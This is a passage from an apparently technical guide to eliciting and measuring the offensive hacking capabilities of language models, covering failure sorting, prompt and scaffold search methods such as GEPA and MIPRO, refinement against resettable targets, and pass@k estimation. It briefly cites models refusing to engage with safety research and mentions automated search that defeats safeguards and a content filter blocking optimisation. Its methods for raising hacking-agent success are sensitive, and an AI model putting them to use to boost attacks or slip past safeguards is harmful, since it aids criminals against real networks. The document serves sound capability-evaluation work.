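METR lists ethical refusals among the spurious failures. For a claim about ability, a refusal is best treated as missing data, like a page that a student left blank. Suppose that out of *N* exercises the model solves *s* and refuses *r*. Had it attempted them all, its success rate would have been somewhere between

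*s*/*N* and (*s* + *r*)/*N*.

If an evaluator with an ordinary customer's account saw 30 successes, 45 failures and 25 refusals, she could place the model's success rate only between 30 and 55 per cent. Counting refusals as failures gives the lower figure, and counting them as successes, which METR permits, gives the higher one. Dropping them gives 30 out of 75, or 40 per cent, but that figure is right only if the refused exercises are as hard for the model as the rest. They may well not be, since a model is more likely to refuse the exercises that look most like real attacks.

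The best remedy is to test the helpful-only model with the safety classifiers off. The evaluator should use it for every exercise, not just the refused ones, so that her score describes a single version of the model. If the developer won't supply it, she can report the range. If her claim covers only the public service, a refusal counts as an ordinary failure, because it stops the customer too. Either way, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks her to record whether the safeguards were on.

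The problem persists in newer models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether coding assistants sabotage safety research. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with some of the work.

### Sorting the 62 failures

The developer in the example has supplied a helpful-only version. The evaluator reads the 62 transcripts and classifies 20 failures as spurious, 14 as trade-offs and 28 as real.

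Of the 20 spurious failures, 8 come from bugs, such as a target machine that never started. The other 12 come from the model's habits, mostly stopping with tokens left or waiting for a confirmation that nobody would send. She fixes the bugs, adds two general sentences to the prompt, and reruns all 20 exercises. The model now succeeds on 5 of the 8 exercises that had bugs and 4 of the other 12.

In the 14 trade-offs, the scaffold had shortened long outputs to save tokens, which hid a line the model needed. She raises the output limit and reruns them, and three succeed. Longer outputs use up tokens faster, so she also reruns ten exercises that the model had already solved. Nine succeed again, and the transcript of the tenth shows a failure unrelated to the change.

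The repairs turned 12 failures into successes, raising the score to 50 out of 100. They took 44 runs, which cost $440. The new score is slightly too high, because only the failed exercises got a second try that could change it. If each of those 34 had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding on a second try without any repair, about three of the 12 gains were luck. Running all the exercises again with the repaired set-up would give a fairer score, for another $1,000.

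Other people could get quite different scores from the same transcripts.

| Sorter | What they do | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | Takes the first pass as it stands | 38 |
| Strict | Repairs and reruns only the 8 outright bugs | 43 |
| The evaluator | Repairs and reruns the spurious failures and trade-offs | 50 |
| Lenient | Treats trade-offs as spurious and counts all 34 as successes | 72 |

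METR's rules allow the lenient version if the evaluator decides during development how to treat trade-offs. Most of the difference between 50 and 72 comes from counting failures as successes instead of rerunning them. Counting them as successes may suit an evaluator who wants a cautious upper estimate and has no money for reruns, but it gives a poor estimate of what the model did. Since a run costs $10, the evaluator should rerun the failures.

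The choice also affects her claim that the criminal group could not get the model to solve more than 40 per cent of such exercises. A score of 38 is compatible with the claim, 43 is too close to 40 to settle it, and 50 is evidence against it. She can rely less on her own discretion by having a colleague sort the failures independently before either of them knows which repairs work. METR also wants a short explanation of every run that counts as a failure, so that an outsider can check the sorting. If she also publishes the number of failures in each class, readers can work out the stricter and more lenient scores.

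### Warning signs

Evaluators who sort failures carefully can still miss a fault in the set-up. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's Barnes describes an evaluation as a protocol more than a data set. The evaluator removes the spurious failures on the development set, runs the test set and then checks for signs of trouble.

One sign that failures don't reflect ability is very high variance between runs of the same task, as in METR's example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The instructions may be ambiguous, the environment may crash now and then, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Such problems are harder to spot in the hacking exercises, where every run scores 0 or 1, because a model that succeeds half the time will have mixed results even if nothing is wrong with the task. The evaluator has to compare the transcripts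 to see whether the failed runs went wrong in the same way.

Failures unrelated to ability are easier to spot on easy tasks. The model's success rate should be close to 100 per cent on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If the model solves 60 per cent of the medium tasks but only 50 per cent of the easy ones, the elicitation is probably at fault, or someone has misjudged the difficulty. METR also suggests applying the whole procedure to a well-known model to check whether its score is roughly as expected.

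A development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has overfitted her prompt and scaffold to the development exercises, though some gap will arise by chance. With scores near 50 per cent on 100 development and 60 test exercises, the difference has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 16 points is weak evidence. Different kinds of failure in the two sets also suggest overfitting. If METR suspects overfitting, it recommends also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development set. The evaluator can do this by running her original baseline on the test exercises for another $600. If the baseline clearly beats the improved version, her changes have lowered the test score.

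## Searching for better prompts and scaffolds without gradients

After her repairs, the evaluator's set-up solves about half of the 100 development exercises, and she has no obvious fix for most of the remaining failures. She could still reword the prompt, add worked examples or reorganise the scaffold, but there are far more ways to do this than she could try by hand. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for better set-ups, using only the results of those already tried.

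### The search problem

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up as a language model program, meaning code that calls a model one or more times. Each kind of call is a module with its own prompt. A hacking scaffold might have one module that plans the attack and another that writes the next command. Each prompt is a template with slots for instructions and worked examples, and the search fills the slots.

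Let *c* be one complete way of filling the slots, and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the development exercises. Let *s*(*c*, *x*) be 1 if a run with *c* finds the flag in exercise *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The search looks for the *c* that maximises the mean score

*Â*(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*c*, *x*ᵢ),

using no more than *B* runs altogether. The mean is an estimate of *A*(*c*), the expected success rate.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues explain why it is hard to optimize the prompts in a program with several modules. People who build such programs usually have few examples and can make few model calls. A slot can hold any text and there are no gradients, so the search has to come up with texts worth trying. The score covers the whole program, so the search also has to work out which of several simultaneous changes made the difference.

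Noise also complicates the search, because the same model with the same prompt may solve an exercise once and fail it the next time. If each of 40 exercises has a 50 per cent chance of success, the mean score has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. A prompt that is really 5 points better than another will then score lower about a third of the time.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Gradient-free optimisation is most straightforward when the input is a list of numbers. Suppose *f*(*x*) is the score of an input *x* made up of *d* numbers. To estimate the gradient, pick a random direction *u*, take a small step ε forwards and an equal step backwards, and compare the two scores:

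*g* = *u* × [*f*(*x* + ε*u*) − *f*(*x* − ε*u*)] / 2ε.

This is the two-point zeroth-order estimate. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only values of *f*, not derivatives. The estimate *g* points along *u* if the score rises in that direction, and the opposite way if it falls. Each comparison measures the slope in only one direction, so the search averages over many directions, and the number of directions needed grows with *d*.

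Dividing by a small step magnifies any noise in the scores. If each score has a standard error of σ, the estimated slope along *u* has a standard error of σ/(√2 ε). Halving the step doubles that error, but a large step can miss the local slope. Suppose the true success rates on the two sides are near 50 per cent and differ by 2 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 5,000 runs on each side to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 point. At $10 a run, estimating the slope in one direction would cost about $100,000.

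CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) avoids the division. It keeps a probability distribution over inputs, with a centre *m*, a step size σ (here a setting of the search, not an error) and a matrix *C* that describes the distribution's shape. In each generation it draws λ candidates,

*z*ᵢ ~ *m* + σ *N*(0, *C*), for *i* = 1, …, λ,

and scores them. It then moves the centre towards the candidates that scored best, and adjusts the step size and shape so that similar steps become more likely. Noise still hurts, though less directly. A poor candidate with a lucky score ranks above a good one with an unlucky score, and the search then moves the wrong way and stretches the distribution in the wrong directions.

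In 2022 this looked like a promising way to get more out of closed models. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) used CMA-ES to improve a prompt made of numbers instead of words. A language model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers put 50 artificial vectors in front of the text and searched for better values for them. In RoBERTa, the model they tested, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The total of 51,200 was too many for CMA-ES, so they searched over 500 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand these into the full prompt. The search could run for 400 generations of 20 candidates each, using 8,000 calls in total. Given only a few labelled examples, it did better than both hand-written prompts and training the whole model with gradients.

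A query-only evaluator can't use this method, because Sun and colleagues assumed a service that accepts vectors and returns the model's numerical score for each candidate word. Text services accept only text, and a vector halfway between two words corresponds to no word anyone could type. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor that inserts vectors at every intermediate layer of the model and so needs even deeper access.

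There was also much less noise. Reading a model's score for a word involves no random sampling, so the same prompt gets the same result each time. Sun and colleagues also did not optimize for accuracy, because counting right and wrong answers gives the search too little information. The checker in a hacking exercise provides only that right-or-wrong result.

### Choosing examples and instructions

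The methods that work through text services leave the numbers alone and choose among whole pieces of text. The simplest is bootstrap few-shot with random search (BFRS), which looks for a good set of worked examples:

1. Run the program on training exercises and keep the record of every run that succeeds.
2. Turn each record into examples for the modules, showing what each module received and what it wrote.
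3. Draw several random sets of these examples.
4. Put each set into the prompts, score the program on separate exercises and keep the best set.

The examples are the model's own successful attempts, so nobody has to write them by hand. The exercises in step 4 have to be separate because an example from the same exercise would give away the solution.

BFRS suits short questions better than long hacking runs. A successful transcript may contain dozens of commands and their output, so a few of them could take up much of the model's context window. The evaluator could shorten them, but then she or another model would have to pick out the steps that mattered.

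MIPRO, introduced by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, searches over instructions as well as examples. It first collects worked examples in the same way. It then asks a language model to write new instructions, given summaries of the data and the program's code, some successful examples, and earlier prompts with their scores. This gives each module several candidate instructions and several candidate sets of examples.

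The last stage is a Bayesian search over combinations of instructions and example sets. In one common configuration of the later version, MIPROv2, each module has 18 of each, which gives 324 combinations for one module and 104,976 for two. The search tries only some of these and builds a statistical model of which choices tend to go with high scores. It divides the combinations it has tried into better and worse ones, and favours choices that are more common among the better ones. It scores each new combination on a small random batch of exercises. From time to time, it takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full set. It finally returns the best combination that has had a full run.

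Small batches suit noisy scores because each instruction appears in many combinations, so the search can pool evidence about it from many small trials instead of testing each combination precisely. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, MIPRO beat simpler optimisers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13 per cent in accuracy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples often produced the largest gains, and that instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules.

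MIPRO's main weakness is that it fixes its lists of candidates before the Bayesian search begins. If every candidate instruction omits something important, the search will not add it, even over thousands of trials.

### Rewriting prompts from transcripts

A failed hacking run produces a long transcript, but BFRS and MIPRO use only its score of zero. The transcript might show that the model found a password in its fourth command and had forgotten it by the thirtieth. A person reading it would know what to change, and current language models can read it too.

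Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a search around this idea. A language model reads the current prompt, a few transcripts, their scores and any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. The search keeps a pool of prompts and goes on rewriting them until it runs out of runs. For a program with one module, it works like this:

```
split the development exercises into FEEDBACK and SELECTION
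pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on every exercise in SELECTION

while runs remain:
    parent = a prompt drawn from the pool by the Pareto rule
    batch  = 3 random exercises from FEEDBACK
    run parent on batch; keep scores, transcripts, error messages
    child  = a language model's rewrite of parent, given that record
    run child on batch
    if child scores higher than parent on batch:
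        score child on every exercise in SELECTION
        add child to pool

return the prompt with the highest mean score on SELECTION
```

In a program with several modules, the search rewrites one module's prompt at a time, in rotation. An optional step called Merge combines two prompts from the pool that have improved different modules.

The Pareto rule decides which prompt to rewrite next. Always picking the one with the highest average tends to get the search stuck, because it keeps polishing one approach after that approach has stopped improving. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that is the best, or tied for best, on at least one exercise, unless another prompt does at least as well on every exercise and better on some. Suppose the pool holds three prompts that have each run once on six exercises:

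| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The search drops prompt B because A solves every exercise B solves, plus one more. It keeps prompt C, despite its lower total, because C solves two exercises that A does not. The search then picks a prompt to rewrite at random, in proportion to the number of exercises on which each is best, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. Later prompts can therefore still draw on whatever in C's wording helps with exercises 5 and 6.

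Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The full method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always rewriting the best prompt gained 6.1 points, and keeping the top four gained 5.1.

The rule is less reliable when every score is a single success or failure. If an exercise has a 10 per cent chance of success whatever the prompt says, the first prompt to succeed by luck becomes the best on that exercise and keeps its place in the pool until another prompt gets lucky there too. The batches of three are also a weak filter. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on every exercise, a rewrite that has no effect on the success rate will beat its parent on three exercises 34 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a rewrite that raises the rate to 60 per cent. Most of the selection therefore happens on the larger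 set, which also uses most of the runs.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should also check what goes into the prompts. GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include "niche and domain specific factual information about the task". This is sensible for a company tuning a product, but the resulting prompt may contain the name of a file in one practice system, which is useless on any other. It may also contain real expertise. If a stronger model does the rewriting, or if the evaluator's error messages hint at the solution, the score no longer measures the tested model alone. A competent criminal group could also use a second model, so this may be acceptable for the evaluator's claim, but she has to report it.

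### Refining the prompt for one target

BFRS, MIPRO and GEPA all look for a prompt that works across many exercises. An attacker with one victim doesn't need that and can instead tailor the prompt to that target during the attack. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*.

In their version, the model attempts an exercise, and the checker reports whether it found the flag. If it failed, the same model reads the transcript and writes advice: one thing to stop doing and one to three ideas to try. The scaffold adds the advice to the opening message and restarts the exercise. After another failure, the model revises the advice using the latest transcript. This method found more flags than the same number of fresh attempts with an unchanged prompt, and each round needed only one extra call to the model.

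Refinement uses the verifier on the same exercise it is being scored on. The verifier doesn't reveal the answer, but its result determines whether the program tries again or stops. Testing a GEPA prompt fixed in advance gives an estimate of how often the model succeeds on a new exercise at the first attempt, while refinement measures how often it succeeds when it can start again after the verifier detects a failure. Both are reasonable measurements, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might attribute the whole difference to better prompting when part of it comes from extra attempts.

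Agrawal and colleagues tried something similar outside security, on tasks that involved writing efficient code for a specialised AMD processor. They gave GEPA the tasks to be solved as its development set, so that it could fit its prompts to them as closely as possible. Code written by GPT-4o with up to ten rounds of correction used on average 4.3 per cent of the processor's vector capacity, and with GEPA this rose to 30.5 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from the feedback, which could include relevant passages from technical manuals. One fixed prompt from the search reached 26.9 per cent, so most of what GEPA had found applied across the tasks. The researchers call these results early.

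### Targets that reset and targets that don't

Refinement requires a target that the attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues call such environments non-stateful. Examples are a program file on the attacker's own computer, which he can take apart as often as he likes, and a stolen list of scrambled passwords. In a stateful environment, he can't undo the effects of his earlier actions. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a clumsy attack on a database may get his IP address blocked. Against such a target, he has to practise elsewhere and then succeed in one attempt.

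Wei and colleagues compared five ways of improving a hacking agent. Four of them need nothing but queries.

| Method | What changes | Are queries enough? | Does it work without resets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts again after a failure | Yes | No |
| Longer runs | The agent gets more turns in one attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | The model writes advice after each failed attempt | Yes | No |
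| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the scaffold, using separate practice exercises | Yes | Yes |
| Self-training | The attacker trains the model on its own successful runs | No | Yes |

Self-training needs the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service, which would be grey-box access. Training on only 33 successful transcripts improved the model's results on new exercises. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times.

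The evaluator's 160 practice systems can all be reset, so the criminal group in her claim could use refinement on them. It mostly couldn't do so on a company's live network, although an attacker can often install a copy of the victim's software and practise on that. A score that includes refinement is therefore better evidence about attacks that someone can rehearse than about attacks that allow only one attempt.

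### Rewriting the scaffold

A search can change the scaffold's code as well as the prompts. For workflow refinement, Wei and colleagues adapted a method called ADAS (automated design of agentic systems). A language model, the "meta agent", reads an archive of earlier scaffolds and their scores and writes a new one. The new code might ask the model for several possible next commands and choose one, or run two commands and keep the more useful result. The researchers ran each new scaffold on practice exercises, added it and its score to the archive, and asked the meta agent for another.

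The researchers used the same model as meta agent and hacker to rule out help from a stronger model. The search still found scaffolds that beat the original on a single attempt. Progress was erratic, and many intermediate scaffolds scored worse than their predecessors. The researchers attribute this to weak feedback, since the meta agent received only an overall success rate for each scaffold. Unlike GEPA's rewriting model, it had no information about where a run had gone wrong.

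Testing took nearly all the time. In each round, running the practice exercises took about two hours on a high-end graphics chip, while writing the new code took under four minutes. The eight-hour total allowed at most three rounds and a final test. A query-only evaluator faces the same imbalance, because comparing new scaffolds takes much longer than writing them. She can avoid some runs by reading the code and discarding plainly broken scaffolds.

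The evaluator should run any generated code on a sealed-off machine and check that it hasn't changed the rules of the test. For example, a scaffold that doubles the number of turns will probably score higher, but because of the larger budget rather than a better design.

### How much searching has gained

The main reported gains range from almost nothing to over 40 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights through trial and error. The comparison used only one model, Qwen3 8B, on six benchmarks. The starting prompts averaged 45.2, GRPO 48.9 and GEPA 54.9, so the 6 per cent is a difference in percentage points. GRPO did better on AIME, a mathematics competition, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32.

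The figure of 35 comes from a test of instruction-following, on which GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's full searches took 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark, 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. That is few by the standards of reinforcement learning, but at $10 a run even the smallest search would have cost the evaluator $18,390.

She can't run reinforcement learning on a closed model, so the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from OpenAI, are closer to her situation. Its average score was 53.0 with the starting prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2 and 65.2 with GEPA.

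*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gains from optimisers. It tested six models on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions. The models averaged 60.5 per cent with the standard prompts of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from Stanford, and 66.2 per cent when asked to reason step by step. With BFRS and MIPROv2, which also used step-by-step reasoning, they averaged 66.3 per cent. GEPA, tested on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, scored below plain step-by-step prompting on four of the six models.

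Wei and colleagues report the largest gain. With a budget of eight hours on one chip, which they price at under $36, they improved their agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 per cent. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and the 36 exercises came from a competition for high-school students. The 40 per cent is relative to the starting score. The agent solved 58 per cent of the exercises at first, so it ended above 81 per cent, or roughly 29 exercises instead of 21.

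Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Wei and colleagues compared a single attempt per exercise with the best of up to 15 refined attempts, so some of the gain would have appeared without any change to the prompt. Aali and colleagues compared their optimisers with models that were already reasoning step by step, and allowed one answer throughout.

Some of the starting prompts in the GEPA study also contained very little instruction. For one benchmark, which requires a program to find facts in several documents, the prompt for the second search gave little more than the names of the input and output fields. It left out that the first search had already happened and that the second should look for what was missing. GEPA's rewritten prompt included both points, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69. On the two mathematics benchmarks, where the program already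 reasoned step by step and the task needed no explanation, the gains were 10 and 6 points. The 10-point gain was measured on 30 problems, each run five times.

In a small study with a similar result, *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) optimised two prompts for spotting faulty program code with GPT-4o mini. The score rose from 37 to 74 per cent with a basic prompt and from 64 to 82 per cent with a more careful one. The worse prompt improved more, but the comparison is rough because the researchers optimised instructions for the basic prompt and examples for the other.

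The type of task also matters. Most of the questions in Aali and colleagues' study were multiple choice, and rewording a prompt can't supply a medical fact the model never learned. They also capped answers at under 200 tokens, which left little room for longer reasoning. A hacking agent can make more kinds of mistakes that instructions could fix, such as losing track of a password or repeating a failed command. GEPA's benchmarks also provided informative feedback, which in the document search included a list of the documents still to be found. The evaluator would have to consult the solutions to write such detailed feedback.

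The type of model may matter even more in 2026. Aali and colleagues tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 Mini, which works through a problem before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. Its average rose only from 70.9 to 73.2 per cent, and it did slightly better without the request to think step by step. Leading models now generally reason in this way, so the easiest gain in that study, from asking for step-by-step thinking, has largely disappeared. Gains from better scaffolds may have lasted longer, but Epoch AI's higher scores after its February 2026 upgrade don't show this, because the group changed its token limits along with its scaffold.

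The evaluator's baseline already lets the model reason in writing and use tools, and she has fixed the most common failures. She should probably expect a better general prompt to add a few points to the model's score with one attempt per exercise, not the 40 per cent gain that Wei and colleagues found. This is a guess, because the studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the only study on hacking used an open model much weaker than the best closed ones.

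### Searching through someone else's service

A closed service's content filter can also block the search. When Lemos and colleagues optimised a program for recognising attempts to get round a model's rules, Microsoft's filter blocked most of their requests, so they had to stop optimising the instructions and search only over examples. An evaluator of hacking skill would face the same problem, which is another reason to ask the developer to switch the classifiers off. People also use automated search to find inputs that defeat safeguards, but that tests the safeguards, not the model's skill.

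Cost is the other obstacle, and searching with a cheaper model may reduce it. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An evaluator could therefore search with a small model at perhaps $1 a run and then try only the best few prompts on the expensive one. The small model has to make some progress on the exercises, because the search can't rank prompts that all fail. It may also have faults that the larger model doesn't, and the search would then waste runs on fixing them.

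### The running example

The evaluator chooses a small reflective search in the style of GEPA, because her transcripts contain far more information than her scores. She divides the 100 development exercises into 60 for feedback and 40 for selection, again keeping near-copies together. The tested model rewrites the prompts itself, so that no other model's expertise gets into them. She fixes the number of turns and the token budget for the whole search.

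Each rewrite costs $60 for the two batches of three runs, plus $400 for the selection exercises if it beats its parent. She stops after 20 rewrites, eight of which reached the selection exercises. Including the starting prompt's $400, the search has cost $4,800.

The best rewrite tells the model to list everything the target exposes before attacking any of it, and to keep a running note of passwords and file locations. She deletes its line about a folder that exists in only one of the feedback exercises, since it could not help anywhere else. The rewrite solved 26 of the 40 selection exercises, compared with 20 for the starting prompt. She picked it because it had the highest of nine noisy scores, so its true advantage is probably smaller than six exercises.

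## Choosing how long and how often the model may try

The evaluator has a better prompt, but she has mostly given the model one run per exercise under a fixed token budget. The criminal group in her claim could let the model work for longer or restart it after a failure. Both use more test-time compute, which is the computing a model does while working on a task rather than during training, and usually raise the score. She has to decide how much of each to allow.

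### Longer runs and more runs

A longer run helps when a task has many steps that build on one another. The model keeps the passwords and access it has gained, while ten short runs would each start over and might all stop before the last step. Extra runs help when success depends on a good start. A model that has misread its target may use all its remaining tokens on the wrong idea, and a fresh run may begin with a better one. Wei and colleagues noted that repeated runs against a real victim also require a target that the attacker can reset.

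*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares separate attempts with a loop in which the model gets feedback and revises its work, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks and giving both approaches the same token budget. With 1,000 tokens per task, separate attempts solved 80 per cent of the tasks and the loop solved 58 per cent. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78 per cent and the loop solved 93 per cent. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the reversal makes sense because a loop needs enough tokens for at least one round of testing and correction.

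In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. It covered 211 programming tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises, and counted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. In AISI's rough figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields. Still, it suggests that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may be the ones that matter most for a claim about danger.

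### The chance of at least one success

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per run has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.

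An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to do this when they tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Run the model *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. Now imagine drawing *k* of these runs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The estimate is the share of draws that contain a success:

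1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose the model succeeds once in 12 runs, and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 792 ways to draw five runs, 462 leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 462/792 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent. This is the chance that the successful run is among the five drawn.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any given set of *k* independent runs fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the fraction in the formula averages over all such sets, so its expected value is also (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Putting the observed success rate of 1/12 into the first formula would give only 35 per cent. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, because underestimating *p* raises the calculated chance of failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

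*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the estimator. The runs must be independent draws from the same model with the same prompt, and *n* should be reasonably large compared with *k*. If *n* equals *k*, each exercise contributes only a 0 or a 1, which makes the estimate noisy. The evaluator also has to fix *n* in advance, because the share of successful runs will overstate *p* if she stops each exercise at its first success.

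The best settings for one attempt may not be the best for many. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An outsider can adjust the temperature only if the developer allows it.

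### Exercises of mixed difficulty

The evaluator draws 20 development exercises at random and runs each five times with her new prompt, allowing up to 50 million tokens a run. The model succeeds in 56 of the 100 runs. She applies the estimator to each exercise and then averages the results.

| Successes in five runs | Exercises | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
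| 4 | 3 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 20 | 56% | 65% | 75% |

Putting the average success rate of 56 per cent into the formula for independent runs would have given a pass@5 of 98 per cent. That would be right only if every exercise were equally hard. But the model solves some exercises almost every time, so extra runs add little there, and it never solved five others.

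The rise from 2 to 87 per cent depends on the same condition. If a model always solves two exercises in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 2 per cent, but more attempts don't raise it.

When exercises vary in difficulty, each extra run can help less than the one before. If every run at an exercise has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, every 34 extra runs halve the chance that all of them fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if a test contains many exercises with very low success rates, the share still unsolved after *n* runs can instead shrink roughly in proportion to *n*^(−α), where α is smaller when there are more such exercises. Halving that share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many runs, or four times as many if α is one half. Correlation between runs slows progress further, because runs that share a mistake fail together.

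A ranking of models can also depend on *k*. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of three problems on which one model's success rates are 0.1, 70 and 90 per cent and a second model's are 5, 10 and 25 per cent. With one run per problem, the first model is expected to solve 53 per cent of the problems and the second 13 per cent. With 20 runs, the first is expected to solve 67 per cent and the second 84 per cent.

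Thousands of runs per exercise are expensive, so researchers want to forecast pass@k from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares forecasting methods that use 10,000 samples in total. But Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that success counts from *n* runs per exercise generally determine pass@k only up to *k* = *n*, even with unlimited exercises. With 16 runs, an exercise the model solves once in a thousand attempts looks almost the same as one it solves once in a hundred thousand. Over 1,000 runs, the model would have a 63 per cent chance of solving the easier exercise at least once, and a 1 per cent chance of solving the harder one.

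Any forecast beyond *n* therefore depends on an assumption about how many exercises of each kind there are. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to check how much this assumption matters. They found that, given what 16 attempts per problem would have shown, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts could have differed by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. In one analysis, a standard forecasting method understated the remaining failures on a set of school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85.

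They also show that if a share *u* of exercises remains unsolved after *n* runs each, the share unsolved after a larger number *k* lies between *u*^(*k*/*n*) and *u*. The evaluator's model left a quarter of the exercises unsolved after five runs. After 50, the unsolved share would be between about a millionth and a quarter, so pass@50 could be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 per cent, before she allows for noise. Her full table of counts would narrow the range somewhat, but she can measure pass@50 directly only by running each exercise more times.

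### Keeping a long run going

A larger token budget helps only if the scaffold can use it. The model's context window may hold 200,000 tokens, while a long hacking run can use millions, partly because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every turn. Context compaction lets the run continue past this limit by replacing its earlier part with a summary written by the model, but the summary may leave out a password that the model needs later.

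A run may also end too early because the model submits a wrong answer. With resubmission, the scaffold accepts the answer and asks the model to improve it or try another approach. The evaluator then has to decide whether to provide verifier feedback, which tells the model whether each answer was right. Without it, the model has to judge for itself when it has finished.

McFadyen and colleagues combined all three techniques in the UK AISI study whose mathematics, medicine and hacking results appeared earlier. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. They added earlier AISI data from two cyber tests that always gave feedback, one covering ten models and the other five. Some of these models were not among the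 original six, so the study includes twelve in total.

The scaffold was deliberately simple. It compacted the conversation at 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions. If a model gave three or more answers in a row without using a tool, a second model checked whether those answers were all the same. The run ended if they were.

### What the larger budgets added

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget in published tests and measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own limit. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

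| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual tokens per run | Tokens allowed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
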